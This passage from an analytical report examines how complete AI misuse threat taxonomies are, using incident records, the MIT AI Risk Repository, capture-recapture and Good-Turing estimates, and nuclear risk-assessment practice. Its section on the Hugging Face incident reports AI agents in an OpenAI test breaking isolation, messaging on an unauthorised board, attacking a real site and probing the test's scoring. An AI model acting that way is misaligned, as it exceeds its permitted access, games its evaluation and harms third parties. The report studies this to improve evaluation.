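The 2018 forecast covers six of the seven areas, at least loosely, while the taxonomy built from cases covers four. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Marchal and colleagues looked only at generative AI over 14 months and relied on media reports. People also try to hide surveillance and weapons development from journalists. Still, the comparison shows that reasoning in advance can find threats that a collection of early incidents leaves out.

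Both missed biology. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that earlier examples of biological misuse had generally come from research settings. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, described them as examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. The newspaper's headline uses the more cautious phrase "possible efforts". For an evaluator, even a possible effort is useful evidence that somebody may be interested, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the effort would have worked.

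Some of the cyber cases are hard to code even though their category is obvious. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. An evaluator could count this as one attack on a technology company or about 200 attacks on organisations of all kinds, depending on how they define "target".

Criminals in the same cluster stole a victim's keys to AI services, then used one of them for about three weeks to attack others. An evaluator would normally code this as API access and assume that the developer could close the attacker's account. Here the account belonged to a legitimate customer, so the developer would have had to notice that somebody else was using it.

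Anthropic concludes from such cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It describes a political activist, several criminals and a state espionage group that each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. It says that a year earlier, this work would have required many skilled people. If this is right, the headcounts in RAND's levels will need revising. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says that they aren't typical, so they can't show how often a lone attacker now does the work of a team.

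### A perfect score on 133 incidents

Researchers can also use incidents to check whether an existing taxonomy covers them all. Huwyler (2025) did this in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* with 133 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Huwyler placed every incident within the taxonomy's nine domains, which include accidents and technical failures as well as misuse.

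| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six domains together | 9 | 7% |

A perfect score means that none of these incidents required a new domain, but the domains may still be too broad to guide a test. The "Misuse" domain alone covers malicious, unethical and unintended uses, from disinformation to employees using AI tools without permission.

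The test also wasn't independent, because Huwyler had already used the same database to decide which threats to prioritise within each domain. The paper doesn't report whether a second person would have classified the incidents the same way, and it describes the sample inconsistently. In the methods section, the sample covers 2019 to 2025, and unreliable outputs and biases are the most common problems. In the results section, it covers less than six months of 2025, and misuse is the most common problem.

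A stricter test would fix the categories first and then apply them to incidents from a later period. Two people would classify each incident separately, and the researchers would report how often they disagreed and how many incidents went into the vaguest categories. Even then, if 133 randomly chosen incidents all fit the categories, up to about 2% of all incidents might not (at 95% confidence). A gap of that size would matter little for everyday fraud, but it could easily include the most serious attacks.

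### Which cases get recorded

Marchal and colleagues searched the media and found mostly fake people and fake evidence, while Guru and colleagues studied accounts banned for hacking and found mostly malware. The two results are compatible because each record depends heavily on who was looking and where.

A case enters any of these records only if somebody detects the harm, discovers that AI played a part and decides to publish it. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that covert operations and less visible harms may be missing from their data. Huwyler suspects that biases and gradual declines in a model's accuracy are underreported because companies deal with them internally. AI developers see only what happens on their own services, and they choose which cases to publish.

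These filters can badly distort the proportions. In an invented example, 1,000 deepfake frauds and 100 covert intrusions happen in a year. If journalists report 10% of the frauds and 1% of the intrusions, the record will contain 100 frauds and one intrusion, so fraud will look 100 times as common as intrusion when it was actually 10 times as common.

Changes in detection can also look like changes in misuse. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of their study to 56.1% in the second. They suggest that attackers are moving towards riskier activities but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

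The sample had about 0.5 higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one in the first half (33.5/66.5) and about 1.3 in the second half (56.1/43.9). If the real mix of users hadn't changed, detection would have to have improved enough to make higher-risk accounts about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample as before, relative to low-risk ones. That would be a big change in a year, so there was probably some real increase in risk. Anthropic hasn't published the detection rates that would settle the question.

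Selective recording of incidents causes the most trouble when evaluators treat a category with no recorded incidents as safe. A recorded incident is good evidence that a threat belongs in a taxonomy, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

### An attack with no malicious user

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. No person had set out to attack the site. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on July 20 that the agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

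METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. In August it reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

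An evaluator could easily code the attack type and the target, and ATT&CK's techniques would describe many of the steps, since they don't depend on who carries them out. The actor would be harder to code, because OpenAI built and ran the agents but wasn't trying to attack Hugging Face, and 700 copies of a program don't clearly fit anywhere on RAND's scale.

Many classifications exclude such a case by definition. Brundage and colleagues considered only people and organisations that set out to undermine someone's security, and Marchal and colleagues left out malfunctions with no discernible actor behind them. Meta covers AI that escapes human control under a separate heading. These exclusions are consistent, because misuse requires somebody to misuse the system, but Hugging Face's defenders still had to deal with an intrusion. The usual safeguards against misuse would have been little help,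 because there was no criminal's account to close.

Evaluators could classify such attacks by asking who chose the target and who chose the steps, instead of asking who the actor is. In a romance scam run by a gang, people choose both. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, people chose the targets and AI carried out much of the work. At Hugging Face, the agents appear to have chosen both the target and the steps.

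## How complete an inventory of threats can be

A developer that calls its list of threats complete could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

| Claim | What could support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every known incident fits | Two people separately sort incidents that happened after the team fixed its categories | Incidents that nobody recorded, and attacks that have yet to happen |
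| Every published risk is included | A documented search of the literature | Risks that nobody has written about |
| Every combination of the chosen dimensions is listed | Counting the cells | Whether these are the right dimensions |
| Every possible threat is covered | Nothing can prove it, though repeated searches that find nothing new make it more plausible | Threats that every search would miss |

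The only completeness claim that can be proved is that a taxonomy covers every combination of its own categories. Murray and colleagues' grid of five actors, four target groups and six vectors has 120 cells, and anyone can check that none is missing. A single incident that fits no category can refute the claim that a taxonomy covers all known incidents. Very broad categories make such an incident unlikely, as Huwyler's showed by fitting all 133 incidents tested.

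Some companies promise to show that no threat outside their testing carries substantial risk. This is slightly weaker than claiming to cover every possible threat, because a company may leave out small threats. But it would have to know something about those threats to judge that they were small.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, is the most thorough attempt to collect published risks. Its current version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, which are taxonomies and other structured lists (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). It covers accidents, discrimination and job losses as well as misuse.

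The team searched for records in April 2024, and citations and experts' suggestions brought the total to 17,288. Software ranked the records by likely relevance, and the team read titles and abstracts until they met several stopping conditions, including that the last 50 records contained nothing relevant. They screened 7,945 records and left 9,343 unread.

This procedure nearly missed an important paper. The team had chosen four key papers that the search had to find. When they met the other stopping conditions, one of the four was still several thousand places down the list. They switched to a different ranking model, and the paper appeared within the first two records. They noticed the problem only because they already knew the paper existed.

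The database search supplied 21 of the 43 documents in the original collection. Another 13 came from following citations and nine from experts. Recommendations have since added 31 more. The team excluded documents that weren't in English or that covered only one industry or one category of risk, so even a detailed taxonomy that covered only biological weapons would normally be left out.

Five researchers copied the risks into the database word for word, counting both categories and subcategories. Different frameworks often describe the same risk, and Jackson and colleagues point out that many entries overlap. The database's 1,725 entries therefore cover fewer than 1,725 different risks.

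Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries in two ways. Their causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each of these has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. Their domain taxonomy has seven domains of harm, divided into 24 subdomains. Misuse is one domain, with three subdomains:

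- disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale
- cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm
- fraud, scams and targeted manipulation

The team built each taxonomy by starting from a published one and revising its categories until they could sort all the relevant risks into it. Because they adjusted the categories to fit these risks, the good fit is not an independent test of the taxonomies. They placed 87% of the entries in the domain taxonomy. The rest lacked detail or didn't meet their definition of a risk. One person coded each entry, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code new risks the same way.

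### What the coverage scores measure

The average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains. The most complete, published by Gipiškis and others in 2024, covers 20.

In 2024, when the repository had 23 subdomains, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that the average framework covered 34% of them and the best, by Gabriel and others, covered 70%. That framework scores 67% in the current paper because the repository's team has since added a subdomain for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. The framework still covers 16 subdomains, but there are now 24 in total.

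A low score can also reflect a narrow purpose. The repository lists Marchal and colleagues' misuse taxonomy as covering only six subdomains, but these include all three under misuse. Even this overstates its coverage, because one of the three combines cyberattacks with biological weapons, and the taxonomy has no category for biological misuse. Critch and Russell's decision tree covers four subdomains, although by its logic it leaves out no societal-scale harm. An evaluator who chose a taxonomy by its score would reject both in favour of one that also discussed environmental damage and job losses.

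### Why agreement among authors is weak evidence

About 60% of the documents mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, while 37% mention fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. These percentages measure what authors chose to write about, not how common each threat is. Recorded misuse consists largely of fraud and impersonation, but authors have good reasons to write about rare catastrophes.

Authors also read one another's work. Three of the 74 frameworks are papers led by Laura Weidinger, published in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the 2022 paper also supplied the starting categories for the domain taxonomy. These three papers provide much less independent support for a category than three papers from unconnected teams would.

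The MIT AI Risk Repository team analyzed AI governance documents and found that they focused mostly on established regulatory concerns such as security and privacy. The team suggests that this may reflect how mature each topic is in policy debates. If so, most official documents will omit a new threat at first, however serious it is.

How close the literature seems to being exhausted depends on how finely it is divided. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the repository grew from about 770 risk categories in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025. Over the same period, 31 additional frameworks produced only one new subdomain. The list of subdomains therefore looks nearly complete, even though each update was still adding hundreds of categories.

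### Estimating what two lists missed

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they haven't caught. They catch some fish from a lake, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, they infer that the first batch was about half of the fish in the lake.

Two lists of threats can play the part of the two catches. Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found half of all scenarios, its 30 must be half of the total:

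N ≈ (40 × 30)/20 = 60

Together the teams have listed 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different scenarios, so about ten are missing.

This works only if finding a scenario on one list makes it no more likely to appear on the other. If both teams read the same reports, they will think of the same scenarios more often. Suppose this raises the overlap from 20 to 27:

| | Independent teams | Teams with common sources |
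|---|---|---|
| First list | 40 | 40 |
| Second list | 30 | 30 |
| On both lists | 20 | 27 |
| Different scenarios listed | 50 | 43 |
| Estimated total | 60 | About 44 |
| Apparent coverage | 83% | 97% |

The teams with common sources have found seven fewer scenarios, yet their combined list looks almost complete.

Keeping the teams apart doesn't fully solve this, because some threats are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 140 threats, 40 obvious and 100 obscure. Each team independently lists an obvious threat 90% of the time and an obscure one 4% of the time. On average, each team will list 40 threats, and about 33 will appear on both lists. The estimated total based on this overlap is about 49, and the teams together will have listed about 47. They will have missed about 93 threats, nearly all of them obscure.

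The teams must also decide whether one team's "phishing a company's accountant" is the same scenario as the other's "invoice fraud by email". If stricter matching cut the overlap in the first example from 20 to 15, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 80 without anyone discovering a new threat.

Software engineers have used the method to estimate how many defects remain in a document after inspection. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that it requires three counts: the defects only the first inspector found, those only the second found, and those both found. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), suitable estimates require at least four inspectors. Evaluators could meet that condition by asking four or more groups with different backgrounds, such as fraud investigators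 and microbiologists, to write their lists separately. However, if each group knew only its own field, the lists would overlap very little, making the estimate too high.

### Estimating the chance of a new type of incident

The Good-Turing estimator, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only one record of incidents, sorted by type. If n is the number of incidents and f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once, then:

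P(next incident is of an unseen type) ≈ f₁/n

If a record contains 200 incidents and 12 types appear only once, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 12/200, or 6%. This is reasonable because 12 of the 200 incidents are of a type that someone who had seen only the other 199 would not have encountered.

*STADS* (2018) applies the estimator to software testing, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species that testers may discover. The inverse of the estimate is the expected number of observations needed to discover a new species. If the estimate is 6%, an analyst should expect to see about 17 more incidents before a new type appears.

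The estimator works well when its assumptions hold. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) tests it on simulated software defects, where the true unseen share is known. With samples of 25, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true unseen share was 27.7%. The average estimate was at least as high as the true share at every sample size, although a single sample can still give too low an estimate.

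An analyst who applies this estimate to threats has to assume that incidents are independent draws from a mix that doesn't change, that every incident is equally likely to enter the record, and that the types are defined sensibly. For example, if the analyst put all 200 incidents under "misuse", no type would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be zero.

These assumptions may be tolerable for everyday fraud over a few months, but they break down for the attacks that worry evaluators most.

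**Rare attacks.** The 6% is a share of future incidents, not of types, so it may include a few unseen types or thousands. If one incident in 10,000 is of a certain type, a record of 200 incidents has a 98% chance of not containing it. If each such attack caused $10 billion in damage, that type would add $1 million to the expected loss per incident.

Minor incidents can make the record look more complete without revealing anything about severe attacks. If analysts added 1,000 romance scams of familiar types, the estimate would fall from 6% to 1%, but they would have learned nothing about biological weapons. States and victims may also conceal the most serious attacks, so these are less likely to enter the record.

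When an attacker looks for what defenders have overlooked, the resulting attack is not a random draw from past incidents. New AI systems also change the mix of possible attacks. Real software similarly changes while people report its defects, which is one reason the 2026 study of software defects used simulations.

The estimator does better at predicting what authors will write. In Slattery and colleagues' table of frameworks, the first 43 contain about 320 mentions of a subdomain, counting each subdomain once per framework. Only one subdomain, AI welfare, appears in just one of them, so the estimated chance that the next mention would be of a new subdomain was about 1 in 320. The other 31 frameworks contain about 290 mentions, so the expected number of new subdomains was 0.9, and one appeared. This single success could be luck, and it gives no estimate of how many threats nobody has written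 about.

### How nuclear regulators treat missing accidents

Nuclear engineers have worked on the same problem for decades. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects plant operators to handle gaps in their knowledge. PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, the method that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted for AI.

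The guidance separates three kinds of uncertainty. Engineers may not know the value of a number, such as how often a pump fails. They may not know which model best describes a process, such as a leaking seal. Or the analysis may leave something out, which is called completeness uncertainty. In an earlier NRC draft, completeness uncertainty includes both phenomena that nobody has recognised and factors that people know about but have no agreed method for analysing.

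Drouin and colleagues give detailed instructions only for known omissions. The operator first checks whether the missing item could matter to the decision. If it could, the operator can add it to the model or carry out a bounding analysis, which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions to set a limit on its effect. For what remains, regulators rely on measures that don't require anyone to name the missing accident. Some of these would also work for AI misuse:

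| Remedy | Use in a nuclear plant | Use against AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding analysis | Show that the omitted hazard would not change the decision even on pessimistic assumptions | Useful when something limits the harm, such as a cap on an agent's spending |
| Redefining the request | Ask permission for a smaller change that the analysis does cover | Useful before release: admit fewer users or remove some of the tools |
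| Defence in depth | Use several barriers, so that one unexpected failure doesn't cause a disaster | Partly useful for hosted models, though an attacker can look for a way past every barrier |
| Safety margin | Build equipment to withstand more than the expected load | Partly useful: act before a model reaches the danger threshold, though nobody knows how far before |
| Monitoring and correction | Track performance and fix problems as they appear | Useful for frequent, recoverable harms on hosted models |

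A bounding analysis can be simple. Suppose a developer hasn't studied how thieves might abuse its shopping agent. If the agent can spend at most $500 a month from each of 10,000 accounts, fraudulent purchases can't exceed $5 million a month, whatever method the thieves use. But this limit covers only purchases. If the agent can also send emails, thieves could use it to defraud people who have no account. For a pathogen that spreads from person to person, any realistic upper limit on the harm would be too high to be reassuring.

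Redefining the request to cover only what has been analyzed is probably the remedy that transfers best to AI. A developer who has studied chatbots but not autonomous agents can release the chatbot and keep the agent back. The developer doesn't need to know which threats the agent would create, only that the analysis doesn't cover them. Neither this remedy nor monitoring works well once people have downloaded the model's weights.

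Engineers have also used decades of experience with reactors, aircraft and spacecraft to estimate how much a system's actual risk exceeds the risk from its known causes of failure. They can then add a margin for unknown causes. Frontier AI has no comparable record from which to calculate one.

A listed hazard can still receive too little attention. Before 2011, many nuclear analysts concentrated on failures inside the plant. They knew about earthquakes and floods, but many thought these did not need detailed analysis. The Fukushima disaster, in which a tsunami flooded a Japanese plant and cut off its power, led the profession to reconsider. An inventory of AI misuse threats can fail in the same way if it includes a scenario that nobody tests.

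### Full grids with a missing dimension

A missing dimension is harder to notice than a missing scenario because it doesn't leave an empty cell in the grid. Suppose an evaluator sorts threats by five attack types, four targets and three levels of access, and writes a scenario for each of the 60 combinations. The grid doesn't record whether a person or an AI agent chooses the steps of the attack, so a human-led intrusion and an autonomous one with the same target and level of access would share a cell. If the scenario for that cell has a person giving the instructions, the evaluator may learn nothing about what the agent would do alone.

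The evaluator could add a dimension for who chooses the steps, with three values: a person, an agent, or both. The grid would then have 180 cells, and the extra detail would require more testing.

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of independent attempts. An evaluator needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, since 1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95. At 29 attempts per cell, testing 60 cells takes 1,740 attempts and testing 180 takes 5,220. If the evaluator can make only 1,740 attempts, each of the 180 cells gets nine or ten, and the chance of seeing a success in a cell falls to 61% or 65%. The finer grid would separate more threats, but the evaluator would miss more of the dangerous results.

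Finer detail also requires more evidence for each estimate. The experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper doubted that the available data justified added complexity. Jackson and colleagues warn that very detailed models can give a false sense of accuracy, because their results may depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. They also point out that the number of possible relationships grows faster than the number of quantities. Five quantities form ten pairs, while ten form 45. Modellers often avoid estimating these relationships by assuming that the quantities are independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

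An evaluator can limit the number of cells by splitting one only when the two halves would need different tests. For example, they might separate human-led from autonomous intrusions but keep romance scams together, whichever dating site the scammers use. Someone still has to notice the difference before applying this rule.

### How many scenarios are enough?

In a September 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues treat coverage of the "risk universe" as an open question. Frontier AI creates so many possible scenarios that any risk model has to focus on a small subset. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on total risk.

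A lower bound can still support some decisions. Suppose a regulator won't accept more than $100 million in expected harm a year. If the listed scenarios add up to $130 million, the system exceeds the limit, and any missing scenarios would only raise the total. If they add up to $60 million, the regulator can't tell whether the system is below the limit, because the missing scenarios might add another $50 million. Jackson and colleagues consider such estimates useful for finding the main routes to harm and comparing safeguards, but less suitable for setting thresholds or providing assurance that a system is safe, uses that need an upper bound or a worst case.

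The total for the listed scenarios may be too high to serve as a lower bound, even though it omits other scenarios. Murray and colleagues' assumptions about safeguards and defences, for example, raise their estimates, and adding overlapping scenarios can count the same loss twice. A regulator should check for these errors before treating the total as a lower bound.

According to the paper, nobody has objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Even cybersecurity, which has well-established taxonomies, has only partial coverage, and coverage is harder to assess for threats with no historical parallel.

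Evaluators could at least agree beforehand on when to stop, for example after three new groups of specialists in a row suggest nothing that would change a test or a release decision. This wouldn't prove the list was complete. If each group had a 30% chance of finding an important omission, all three would still find nothing important about 34% of the time. Evaluators could also borrow a check from the MIT team's search by choosing a few known but unusual scenarios in advance, keeping them from the specialists, and seeing how many the specialists found.
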